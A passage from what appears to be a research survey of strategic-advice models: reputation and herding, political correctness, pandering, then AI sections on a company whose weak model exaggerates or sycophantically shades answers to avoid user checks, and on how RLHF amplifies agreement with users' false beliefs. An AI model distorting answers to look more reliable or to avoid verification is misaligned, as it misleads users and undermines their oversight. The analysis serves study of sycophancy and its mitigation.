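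*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) models an advisor whose signal varies in strength up to a fixed limit. In equilibrium, he can convey at most two distinct messages, however many are available to him. That maximum depends on the model's mathematical assumptions, and the paper gives an example with a different distribution of signals in which he can convey three.

A strong prior can prevent this advisor from giving any credible advice. Suppose there are two possible states, and his signal is equally likely to come from an informative source or to be pure noise. He is credible only if the decision-maker gives state 1 a probability between 49.3 and 50.7 per cent. No advisor, however good his reputation, can be informative if that probability is below one third or above two thirds, because everyone would claim evidence for the state she already favours. These ranges are so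 narrow partly because signals in this model have limited strength. With normally distributed signals, which can be arbitrarily strong, some advice remains credible. There is some experimental support for the general pattern. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people in the laboratory reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain.

The same example produces herding. If the decision-maker begins with even odds and the first advisor favours state 1, she raises its probability to 62.5 per cent. That is outside the range in which a second advisor of the same quality is credible, so he repeats what the first one said and she learns nothing from him. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) began this line of work in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, where managers protect their reputations by ignoring their own information and imitating other managers' investments.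 They attribute this mainly to their assumption that good managers' signals are more alike than weak managers' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen get herding without that assumption.

In theory, the evaluator could remedy this by committing in advance to judge the advisor only by the distance between his report and the actual return. He would then do best to report 6. But once she knows the return, she has a reason to break that commitment, because she can also infer something about his signal from the report, which helps her judge how talented he is.

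### When advisors exaggerate

Many forecasters compete for prizes, such as the publicity the *Wall Street Journal* has given the winners of its forecasting surveys. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a winner-take-all contest pushes reports away from the prior. Most forecasts cluster around 10, so a forecaster who is right about an unusual return shares the prize with fewer people. In a very large contest with the running example's numbers, a forecaster with a signal of 2 reports 5.06 instead of 6. If he moved any farther from 10, the lower chance of being right would outweigh the benefit of facing fewer rivals.

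This kind of distortion does less harm because the decision-maker can correct for it if she knows the contest's rules or has enough past forecasts to learn from. On average, the return differs from 10 by about 0.8 points for each point that a contestant's report differs from 10.

Advisors who know how good they are may exaggerate even without a contest. A talented advisor relies more on his signal, so his estimates tend to lie farther from the prior, and a less talented one can imitate him by reporting more extreme estimates. Advisors exaggerate in this way when the evaluator expects them to report their own estimates. If she expects raw signals, they still shade their reports towards the prior, though the more able ones do so less.

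Advisors who know their own ability also find it easier to contradict a strong prior. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, such advisors always convey some information, because only a confident expert would risk contradicting what everyone believes. The contradiction is then a sign of talent, which partly protects the expert if he turns out to be wrong. Real forecasters may face several of these pressures at once. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and outright bias in one model and shows how researchers can estimate it from data.

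### Advisors who fear looking biased

An advisor may worry that people will doubt his motives even if he is confident of his competence. Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is an ill-conceived response to racism. If he tells a policy-maker so, she will think it more likely that he is racist, and she will discount his advice on other subjects. He may therefore recommend affirmative action against his own judgement, even if he cares only about good policy.

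The model has two periods, and in Morris's example a financial advisor advises an investor. In state 1 she should put money into a risky asset, and in state 0 she should stay out. The two states are equally likely in each period. The more likely she thinks state 1 is, the more she invests. The advisor's signal is right with a fixed probability, say 75 per cent. A good advisor wants what is best for the investor, while a bad one wants her to invest as much as possible. She thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and she sees the true state after each decision.

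In the second period, the advisor no longer has a reputation to protect, so a good advisor reports his signal honestly and a bad one always says "invest". If the advisor's reputation is still 0.5, a decision-maker who hears "invest" thinks state 1 is 58 per cent likely. If his reputation has risen to 0.9, she thinks state 1 is 70 per cent likely. Both kinds of advisor therefore want to enter the second period with a good reputation, the bad one because he wants to sell more and the good one because he wants her to believe him when he has good news.

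In any informative equilibrium, a bad advisor must say "invest" more often than a good one in the first period. Otherwise saying it would not hurt his reputation, and he would say it every time. "Invest" is therefore always evidence of bias. If both decisions matter equally to a bad advisor, he says "invest" regardless of his signal. If good advisors are honest, the investor's beliefs change as follows.

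| First-period advice | What turns out to be right | Reputation afterwards (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" | Investing | 0.43 |
| "Invest" | Staying out | 0.20 |
| "Stay out" | Either | 1 |

When investing is the right choice, a bad advisor always recommends it, while a good one does so only 75 per cent of the time. Even a correct recommendation to invest therefore slightly raises the probability that the advisor is bad.

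A good advisor whose signal favours investing would help the investor today by telling the truth, but saying "stay out" would convince her that he is good and make his later advice more useful to her. With these numbers, he stays honest unless the later decision matters about 12 times as much to him as the present one. Morris's mechanism is therefore weak when the two decisions have similar stakes, and more dangerous when an advisor who hopes to influence major decisions later has to give an unpopular answer on a minor one now.

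As his concern for reputation grows, the good advisor's lying reinforces itself. If good advisors sometimes say "stay out" against their evidence, the investor learns less about the asset from hearing it, so each further lie does less damage. "Invest" becomes a stronger sign of bias, so saying it honestly hurts a good advisor's reputation more. Bad advisors also start saying "stay out", because "invest" now does more harm to their reputations and is less likely to persuade the investor.

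Morris proves that babbling is the only equilibrium if the later decision matters enough. Suppose the advice did convey some information. Good advisors would want so strongly to distinguish themselves from bad ones that they would stop saying "invest" unless it barely hurt their reputation, which would require good and bad advisors to behave almost identically. But if saying "invest" did so little harm and still moved the investor, bad advisors would say it every time, and the two kinds would no longer behave alike, which is a contradiction.

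A longer relationship doesn't necessarily make advice more informative. An honest advisor would earn a good reputation eventually, but a patient one may decide that a few early lies are worth telling to earn it sooner. Morris gives an example with unlimited repetition in which no informative equilibrium exists, even if the good advisor is extremely patient.

Keeping track of an advisor's reputation can help an investor in two ways. Bad advisors may give less biased advice to protect their reputations, which Morris calls the discipline effect. She also learns which kind of advisor she has, which he calls the sorting effect. But the political correctness effect hurts her, because good advisors may lie. With the numbers above and equally important decisions, she gets only the sorting effect, since bad advisors always say "invest" and good ones remain honest. If the advisor babbles in the first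 period, she gets no useful advice and learns nothing about him. She would then do better if she could promise to ignore the first period when judging his later advice.

These results depend on everyone knowing which way a bad advisor is biased. If some bad advisors always favoured investing and equally many always opposed it, a good one could report either signal without looking biased. If advisors could choose from more than two reports, though, Morris expects them to cluster in the middle. An advisor can also remain honest if he can prove what his signal was, or if his information is perfect and the investor can therefore treat any mistake as proof of bias.

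The good advisor lies to avoid saying what a biased person would say, which isn't always sycophantic. The investor isn't hoping to hear "stay out", and her prior is evenly balanced. The lie becomes sycophantic if the evaluator also disagrees with the suspect opinion, as people often do when an opinion offends them.

### Getting a proposal accepted

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an advisor who has no reputation at stake but still recommends options he knows to be worse. For example, a chief executive might ask a board to fund one of two projects. They agree about which project is better, but the board can also keep its money, which benefits only the board.

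In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two is worth either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely, and only the executive knows the actual values. Suppose keeping the money is worth 5.25 to the board. If the executive always recommended the better project, he would recommend project one only when it was worth 7, and project two only when project one was worth 1. Project two would then be equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, so the board would reject it. Knowing this, the executive would never recommend project two, even when it was worth 6 and project one was worth 1.

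Project two becomes acceptable to the board if the executive is sometimes dishonest. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, he recommends the inferior project one 40 per cent of the time. A larger share of his recommendations of project two then come from cases where it is worth 6, which raises its average value when recommended to exactly 5.25. The board always accepts project one and accepts project two a quarter of the time. When the values are 1 and 4, he is therefore willing to recommend either project, because a one-in-four chance of 4 is worth the same to him as a certain 1.

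Che and colleagues call this pandering, though the advisor favours project one and the board would have preferred project two without advice, since it is worth more on average (5 against 4). He favours project one because his recommendation of it is more impressive. The board would have to be sceptical of project two, which looks good on paper but rarely turns out to be outstanding.

The board's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 5.7, compared with 6 if it let the executive choose. If the board could commit to accepting project two a quarter of the time regardless of what it inferred, the executive would have no reason to misreport which project is better, and the board would get about 6.1. Without such a commitment, if keeping the money were worth more than 5.5, the board would always keep it, whatever the executive recommended.

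### What the models assume

| Model | What the advisor wants | What the evaluator learns | Direction of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | To look well informed, knowing how good he is | The state, at a fixed rate that may be zero | Towards her prior |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, reputation | To look well informed, without knowing how good he is | The state, always | Towards her prior if she expects honesty; vague but unbiased in equilibrium |
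| Ottaviani and Sørensen, contest | To be closest to the truth | The state, always | Away from the prior |
| Morris | Good decisions now and influence later, if he is good | The state, always | Away from what a biased advisor would say |
| Che and colleagues | To get the best project he can past the decision-maker | Nothing beyond the recommendation before she decides | Towards the option that looks better when he recommends it |

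Revealing the truth afterwards helps more in some models than in others. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, it can make weak editors completely honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert remains vague even though the evaluator always sees the outcome, because she uses the outcome to judge his signal as well as his forecast. Morris's good advisor can lie even when he knows the outcome will prove him wrong, because in that model a wrong answer that seems honest harms his reputation less than a correct answer that sounds biased.

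## Theory: an AI company that wants its model to look reliable

An AI company might advertise that its new model answers 96 per cent of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly. Someone with a tax question learns little from that about how well the model handles tax. From the model's answer she learns something about her taxes and also gets a clue about whether the model is as good at tax as at mathematics. The company wants her to think it is, because otherwise she may switch to a competitor. Cheng and Reshidi work out how such a company would want its model to answer when agreement earns no reward.

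### The advertised model and the weak one

The decision-maker and the company share the running example's prior, a return of 10 per cent with a variance of 4. Cheng and Reshidi measure a model's precision by the weight it should give its own signal, so a model with a precision of 0.3 moves its estimate 30 per cent of the way from the prior to its signal. In their numerical case, the company advertises a precision of 0.97, but the model's actual precision on the decision-maker's topic is 0.3.

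She doesn't know whether the model is as precise on her topic as the company advertises. If it is, it reports its estimate honestly, by assumption. If it is weaker, it follows a reporting policy that she knows and the company committed to in advance. The policy can stretch or shrink the distance between an estimate and her prior, but it can't reverse the order of two estimates.

After reading the report, the customer may check it, which reveals the true return. She then uses Bayes' rule to work out the odds that she has the advertised model rather than the weak one. The company maximises the average logarithm of those odds. Evidence from separate questions adds up in logarithms, so the company keeps a customer longest by losing as little as possible in log odds on each answer.

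With these precisions, honest reports from the two models would look quite different.

| | Advertised model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of honest reports around 10 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard deviation of their errors | 0.35 points | 1.67 points |

The advertised model gives bolder answers because it has better evidence, and its answers are also closer to the truth.

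### What costs the company credibility

The company's loss has three parts. The first arises even if the decision-maker never checks anything. An honest weak model gives more answers close to 10 than the advertised model would. She sees only one answer, but she knows how often each model would give it. An answer of exactly 10 is 1.8 times as likely to come from an honest weak model as from the advertised one, while an answer of 6 is about 56 times as likely to come from the advertised one. On average, an honest answer from the weak model lowers her log odds that the model is the advertised one by 0.24, equivalent to cutting the odds by about a fifth.

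The second part is the damage from a check. Even an honest weak model tends to miss by more than the advertised model would. If v_L and v_H are the error variances of the weak and advertised models, each check lowers the log odds by an average of

D₀ = ½ [v_L/v_H − 1 − ln(v_L/v_H)].

Here v_L is 2.8 and v_H is 0.12, so D₀ is 9.6. One check therefore does about 40 times as much damage as an honest answer she leaves unchecked.

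The third part comes from distortion. If the model reports m when its own estimate is t, a check makes the company lose a further (m − t)²/(2v_H) on average. This loss is 4.2 for an answer moved by one point, but only 0.04 for an answer moved by a tenth of a point.

### Constant checking leads to exaggeration

Suppose she checks every answer with the same probability, a. The company can't change how often she checks, so it balances the first part of the loss against the third. Its best policy multiplies every estimate's distance from 10 by a factor k, which solves

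1/k − (0.3/0.97)k = 10a(k − 1).

The left side is the benefit of stretching answers slightly more, which makes them look more like the advertised model's. The right side is the extra loss when a check reveals the distortion. At k = 1, which is honest reporting, the benefit is 0.69 and the loss is zero for any value of a, so the company always gains from some exaggeration.

| Share of answers she checks | Stretch factor k | Report when the model's own estimate is 9 |
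|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 8.81 |
| All | 1.06 | 8.94 |

The opposite happens in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of a newspaper. The newspaper can name only one of two states, so a weak editor who reports honestly gives the expected answer too rarely.

If she never checks, stretching the weak model's reports by a factor of 1.80 gives them the same spread as the advertised model's, so she can't tell the two models apart. A report of 8.2 might be the advertised model's honest estimate, or the weak model's estimate of 9 stretched to 8.2. If she thinks the two models are equally likely, her best guess is 8.6. Her average squared error rises from 1.46 with honest reporting to 1.65, still far below the 4 she would have with no advice. Half of that increase falls on people who have the advertised model, because they discount good advice.

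### Checking surprising answers can reverse the direction

People may accept an answer that matches their expectations and look more closely at one that doesn't. Cheng and Reshidi call this *surprise-based verification*. An answer near 10 then has an advantage, because she is less likely to check it and the company loses 9.6 each time she checks.

The company now aims for a modified version of the advertised model's distribution of answers. It multiplies the frequency of each answer by e^(−9.6α), where α is the chance that she checks that answer. If this target is more concentrated around 10 than the weak model's honest reports, every optimal policy pulls some reports toward 10, which makes them sycophantic.

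The steepness of the checking rule therefore matters. Suppose the chance of a check is proportional to the square of the answer's distance from 10, up to 100 per cent. We can compare the standard deviation of the weak model's honest reports, which is 1.1 points, with the target's.

| Chance of a check at 1, 2 and 3 points from 10 | Standard deviation of the target | Pull on honest reports |
|---|---|---|
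| 1%, 4%, 9% | 1.5 points | Outward |
| 3%, 12%, 27% | 1.1 points | Almost none |
| 6%, 24%, 54% | 0.8 points | Inward |

Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never exactly optimal, whatever the checking rule. A small distortion causes almost no loss, so honesty could be optimal only if, at every distance from the prior, checking exactly offset the benefit of looking like the advertised model. It can't, because that benefit grows without limit as answers move further from the prior, while the average loss from checking an honest answer never exceeds 9.6.

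But the middle rule in the table comes very close. It offsets the benefit of distorting for answers up to 5.8 points from 10, and an honest weak model gives fewer than one answer in a million beyond that. The company gains practically nothing by distorting, although the decision-maker checks less than 4 per cent of the weak model's answers. She would have to know both precisions to choose this rule deliberately, so it isn't a practical remedy. Still, Cheng and Reshidi's conclusion that no way of checking makes the model honest is true only in a strict sense.

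In their own numerical case, the chance of a check rises much faster near the prior. In the running example's units, she never checks an answer of 10, checks 23 per cent of answers one point away, and never checks more than 25 per cent. The weak model is sycophantic whenever its own estimate is within about a point and a half of 10, which covers about 85 per cent of its estimates. Beyond that it exaggerates, because a bolder answer is hardly more likely to be checked. The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how far the model shades its estimates, only how often.

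Other checking rules make the model sycophantic about a different range of surprises. If the checking rate starts to rise only at some distance from the prior, the model exaggerates small and large surprises but understates medium ones. With these precisions, even a decision-maker who checks 90 per cent of unsurprising answers will get some sycophantic ones if the rate rises steeply enough towards 100 per cent as answers become more surprising.

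As the advertised precision approaches 1, sycophancy spreads to every range of estimates where checking rises with surprise. The benefit of imitation becomes negligible next to the cost of a check, and the company in effect chooses each report to minimise

α(m) × [v_L + (m − t)²].

Suppose she checks 20 per cent of answers that match her prior, and that this rate rises by five percentage points for each point between the answer and her prior. If the model's estimate is 8, an honest report has a 30 per cent chance of being checked. The company's loss is smallest if the model reports 8.25.

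### Predictions for different topics

Sycophancy should vary with the model's precision on each topic. If the model is nearly as precise as advertised, a check reveals little, so the model has little reason to avoid one. It also gains little by imitating a model with the advertised precision. That gain shrinks in proportion to the gap between actual and advertised precision, but the harm from a check shrinks with the square of the gap, so the small distortion that remains is mostly exaggeration.

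If the model has almost no information about a topic, its honest answers all lie close to the prior and would reveal its ignorance, so it exaggerates in this case too. Sycophancy can be common only between these extremes.

So a larger gap between advertised and actual precision need not mean more sycophancy. If the company advertises a precision of 0.99 instead of 0.97 and the actual precision stays at 0.3, each check does more damage and sycophancy tends to spread. If the advertised precision stays at 0.97 and the actual precision falls towards zero, the gap also widens, but sycophancy eventually disappears.

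Cheng and Reshidi also compare how far the model shades its answers on different topics. They divide the uncertainty it still has about the state by the variance of its honest answers, which gives 2.3 for a precision of 0.3 and 0.67 for a precision of 0.6. If the advertised precision is high enough, the model shades more on the topic with the higher ratio, relative to the usual spread of its answers there. This assumes people check comparable surprises equally often on both topics, which they may not do if tax law is harder to look up than arithmetic.

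Existing comparisons of topics don't isolate the mechanism. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that most models accepted false premises more often on problems they couldn't solve. *PARROT* (2025), as cited by Cheng and Reshidi, found that models yielded more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. Human raters probably also find the harder questions more difficult to grade, so a reward for agreement could produce the same pattern.

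### Do people check what surprises them?

The model takes checking behaviour as given, and its prediction of sycophancy depends on people checking more when an answer surprises them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answers, and logged the websites they visited. Eighty-two consulted sources other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 on none. Participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but the correctness of its answer made no detectable difference.

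This looks more like constant checking. The company's loss is proportional to the chance of a check, so it has the same incentives whether some people always check and the rest never do, or everyone checks at the average rate. In either case, it should exaggerate. But the questions were obscure, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Few participants can have firmly expected a particular answer, so Yazan and colleagues didn't really test the effect of surprise.

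People's accounts better fit the idea that they check answers that surprise them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified a model's output and 51 per cent said they did so selectively. Some of the selective checkers mentioned checking answers that seemed wrong or strange.

An experiment with news stories in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, 2025) gave mixed results. Americans could check up to nine of 18 stories by pressing a button. Democrats were seven to nine percentage points more likely to check stories that favoured Republicans, but Republicans, who made up only 18 per cent of the sample, were no more likely to check stories that favoured Democrats. In a follow-up, people were 15 percentage points less likely to check a story they had seen before.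 The paper also cites an experiment by Walter and colleagues in which people were more inclined to check an article they thought was accurate.

A rational decision-maker would not necessarily check surprising answers more. If both models report honestly, a surprising answer probably came from the advertised model, so it leaves less uncertainty. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, the remaining variance is 0.44 after the surprising answer of 7 and 1.84 after the less surprising answer of 10. A decision-maker who wants only an accurate estimate should therefore check the 10 first. Checking surprising answers more becomes rational when the stakes rise with surprise faster than the uncertainty falls, for example if her employer blames her for errors only when she departs from the status quo.

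Cheng and Reshidi derive this condition by assuming honest reports, though their theory predicts distorted ones. Someone who knew the model shaded answers towards her view might start checking the ones that agreed with her, which would weaken the incentive to shade. Cheng and Reshidi don't solve for a pattern of checking and reporting in which neither side would gain by changing what it does.

### What the decision-maker knows and learns

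The theory also assumes that the decision-maker knows the reporting policy. Real users disagree even about where sycophancy comes from. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who considered it a deliberate business decision and others who blamed the training process. People may learn from experience roughly how much to discount AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together, with a larger effect among those who used AI at least weekly.

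The company can gain from exaggerating more if she misunderstands the policy. Suppose she checks a quarter of answers but wrongly believes that a weak model would report honestly. Bold answers then impress her more than they should, and the company's best stretch factor rises from 1.19 to 1.41. If she checked fewer than about 7 per cent of answers, the company would gain from exaggerating without limit.

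The assumption that a check reveals the exact truth also has a large effect. Cheng and Reshidi correctly note that a noisy check would be weaker evidence but would still give the weak model a reason to avoid scrutiny. However, that reason can become very weak. If a check measures the return with an error variance of 1, the average cost of a check falls from 9.6 to 0.59. With these precisions, their condition for guaranteed sycophancy then fails, however steeply checking rises. Real checks may be even noisier. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited a larger number of conventional websites were no more accurate, although those who consulted more AI sources were.

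The most doubtful assumption may be that people judge a model's reliability by the boldness of its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a series of conversations with assistants that argued for either right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time. The study couldn't test boldness directly because its questions had only two possible answers, but participants showed little ability to judge reliability without learning the correct answers.

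If people learn about reliability only from checks, the first part of the company's loss disappears. Honest reporting is then optimal under constant checking, and sycophancy results whenever more surprising reports are checked more often. The model therefore needs a sophisticated decision-maker to predict exaggeration, but it still predicts sycophancy with a much simpler one.

### Telling this mechanism apart from a reward for agreement

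Cheng and Reshidi present no evidence that any company chooses its reporting policy this way. To test the mechanism, researchers would first need to know how surprise affects whether people check an answer. They could ask people for a numerical forecast, randomly vary how far the assistant's answer is from it, and record whether each person consults another source before deciding. If people weren't more likely to check answers that were further from their forecasts, this explanation of sycophancy would fail for those users.

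Researchers would also need the model's own estimate. One way to approximate it, used by Atwell and colleagues, is to ask the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each outcome, then calculate what Bayes' rule implies. They compare the result with the probability the model states when the user has expressed a view. Unlike tests that count only how often a model gives in to a wrong answer, this comparison could detect exaggeration as well as sycophancy if applied to numerical forecasts.

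The way the distortion varies with disagreement would then help distinguish a wish to avoid scrutiny from a wish for approval. An advisor who puts a fixed weight on approval shades his answer more the more he disagrees. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny has its model shade answers only where people check more surprising answers more, and exaggerate where checking levels off. If models kept moving farther towards the user's view even where checking had levelled off, a reward for agreement would explain the data better.

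A more decisive test could be to train copies of one model with graders who penalise only the errors they find. One group of graders would check a random sample of answers, and the other would check the same number but concentrate on surprising ones. If the mechanism works, only the second group should produce a sycophantic model. That result would also show that no company has to plan the policy, because ordinary graders who look harder at answers they doubt would be enough.

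## Theory: how training on human approval can increase agreement

A user asks a language model whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it does but isn't sure. Muscle doesn't turn into fat. Suppose that before any training on human ratings, the model endorses his mistake in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this question as an example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they work out when training will raise that percentage. In their account, raters only have to prefer some answers to others, and nobody has to plan a reporting policy as Cheng and Reshidi's company does.

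Shapira and colleagues call an answer sycophantic if it endorses a false belief the user has expressed. They compare the answer with the truth, not with the model's own estimate, and exclude mistakes the model would make even if the user expressed no view.

### From comparisons to rewards

Raters compare answers in pairs, but training needs a score for each answer. Developers commonly get one from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the probability P that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

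P = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), or equivalently gap = ln(P/(1 − P)).

The second expression is the log-odds of the preference. The gap is 0 if raters are evenly split, 0.41 if 60 per cent prefer the first answer, 1 if 73 per cent do and 4.6 if 99 per cent do. A near-unanimous preference therefore affects the rewards far more than a mild one.

Suppose raters prefer any answer that endorses the user's false belief to any answer that corrects it 73 per cent of the time. Every endorsing answer then gets a reward one point higher than every correcting answer. The *reward tilt* is the average reward for endorsing answers minus the average for correcting answers, and here it is 1.

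### How optimisation changes the mix of answers

Developers next adjust the model to earn higher rewards without moving too far from the base model, the version they started with. In the standard formulation, they maximise

average reward − (1/η) × divergence from the base model.

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The *optimisation strength* η sets how much divergence the developers will accept for a given gain in reward. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability of giving each answer by e^(η × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

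In the example, correcting answers have a reward of 0 and keep a weight of 1. At η = 1, endorsing answers get a weight of e, or 2.72, so their new share is

(0.3 × 2.72)/(0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) = 54 per cent.

At η = 2, the weight is 7.39 and the share is 76 per cent. Training on the approval of raters who favoured agreement about three times in four has raised the rate at which the model endorses the mistake from less than a third to about three-quarters. Stronger optimisation would raise it above the raters' own rate of favouring agreement, to 90 per cent at η = 3.

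Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Let A be 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Then

change in endorsement = Cov(A, e^(η × reward)) / average of e^(η × reward),

where the covariance and the average are both over the base model's answers. Endorsement rises exactly when endorsing answers have the higher average weight. If η is small, this simplifies to

change ≈ η × p(1 − p) × reward tilt,

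where p is the base model's rate of endorsement. With weak optimisation, the sign of the tilt settles the direction.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model's probability of endorsement is one half. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model very likely to give the right answer is practically immune to the increase in agreement. That holds only while optimisation is moderate, because a given increase in η multiplies the odds of endorsement by the same factor whatever their starting value. With a tilt of 1, a base rate of 1 per cent rises to 3 per cent at η = 1, but to 60 per cent at η = 5.

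Developers can also use *best-of-N* selection, which leaves the model unchanged, generates N answers to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance formula for this method, in which only the ranking of the answers matters. If every endorsing answer outranks every correcting one, however narrowly, the best of four answers endorses the mistake unless all four correct it. The user therefore sees an endorsing answer 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent of the time, the same share as at η = 2.

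### When most raters prefer agreement

A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive tilt. Suppose that in 90 per cent of pairs with one endorsing and one correcting answer, raters prefer the endorsing answer 60 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, perhaps because the endorsing answer is absurd, they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. Endorsing answers win 54 per cent of all the comparisons, but the average log-odds are

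0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09.

The tilt is slightly negative because the few crushing defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

But a negative tilt gives the user little protection. If the same tenth of endorsing answers suffers all the heavy defeats, optimisation soon eliminates those answers and then favours the other endorsing answers. Endorsement falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point before it starts to rise, and it passes its original level at an η of about 0.1.

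The reverse can also happen, as Shapira and colleagues show with an example in which a few corrections score very highly. In the last column below, all endorsing answers score 1, while 5 per cent of corrections score 4 and the rest score 0.

| Optimisation strength η | Endorsing answers always earn 1 more (tilt 1) | Mild preference for endorsement, with a few crushing defeats (tilt −0.09) | A few outstanding corrections (tilt 0.8) |
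|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 32% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 46% | 2% |

To predict the effect of strong optimisation, developers would need to know the best-rewarded answers of each kind as well as the averages.

The tilt equals the average log-odds exactly only if raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and real preferences may not. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favour endorsement by 0.32 but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that if the average log-odds favour endorsement strongly enough, the fitted rewards will too, even when the formula fits poorly. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the formula is off by two percentage points on average, the tilt can be at most 0.22 below the average log-odds.

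### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and to correct the user. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

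On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the average reward was higher for agreement. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Next, they divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had no instruction to agree or disagree. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. Some relationship was almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. Still, the result shows that a tilt measured on artificial answers also applies to answers that another model gives naturally.

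They also compared this second model with a version that its developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This agrees with the theory, but a comparison of one pair of models can't show that the tilt was the cause.

The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is a share of prompts and doesn't measure the size of the tilt. On most prompts the rewards were higher for correction, so optimisation could reduce sycophancy overall if those tilts were larger. Some of the measured tilt may also come from style. The instruction to support the user told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, and Shapira and colleagues note that reward models may score the resulting assertive, encouraging tone highly. They didn't control for length or sentiment. A preference for agreement would also be harmless on some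 of their prompts, such as the version in which the user suggests the correct answer and a sample question that asks for the model's favourite colour.

The reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. But size alone doesn't remove the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, two newer Skywork models with 8 billion parameters were swayed by users' wrong answers less often than a model from the same DeBERTa family as the smallest of the three. A third 8-billion-parameter model, from AllenAI, was still swayed on 76 per cent of the grade-school mathematics problems it had otherwise judged correctly.

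### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They require that the model endorse the user's mistake no more often than the base model did. Among the models that meet this requirement, they look for the one that diverges least from the model that ordinary training would produce.

That divergence has two parts, one that depends on the split between endorsing and correcting answers and one that depends on the mix of answers within each group. The requirement concerns only the split, so the best solution leaves the mix within each group unchanged. Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every endorsing answer shifts the split without changing the mix, because it multiplies the weights of all endorsing answers by the same factor, e^(−ηλ).

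Let M₁ be the average of e^(η × reward) over the base model's endorsing answers, and M₀ the average over its correcting ones. With the penalty, the endorsing share is

p × M₁e^(−ηλ) / [p × M₁e^(−ηλ) + (1 − p) × M₀].

This equals p, the base rate, when M₁e^(−ηλ) = M₀. Solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1/η) × ln(M₁/M₀).

If M₁ is smaller than M₀, ordinary training already reduces endorsement and no penalty is needed. In the first column of the table above, the right penalty equals the tilt, which is 1, for every value of η. In the second column, the tilt is negative, so a developer who looked only at average rewards would not have imposed a penalty, but the right penalty at η = 2 is 0.35.

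The penalised model also scores higher on the original training objective than any other model that meets the requirement. But it is no better than the base model, and in the example it still endorses the mistake 30 per cent of the time.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that prevents endorsement from rising on average. Endorsement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. Both versions apply only when the user is wrong, so developers would have to know during training when users are wrong. They would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader scores it as less sycophantic.

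Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, although they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Their theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. Real reward models learn from limited data, and training can exploit their mistakes in ways unrelated to raters' preferences.

### Why raters might prefer agreement

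Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for the raters' bias. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share his belief. Or they may share his misconception and choose the answer that matches their own view, as Prendergast's supervisor does. If the second explanation is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people, but they haven't tested this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the preference for agreement was small in three collections of human ratings and varied between them, but the collections differ in too many ways to show whether rating answers to one's own prompts strengthens the bias.

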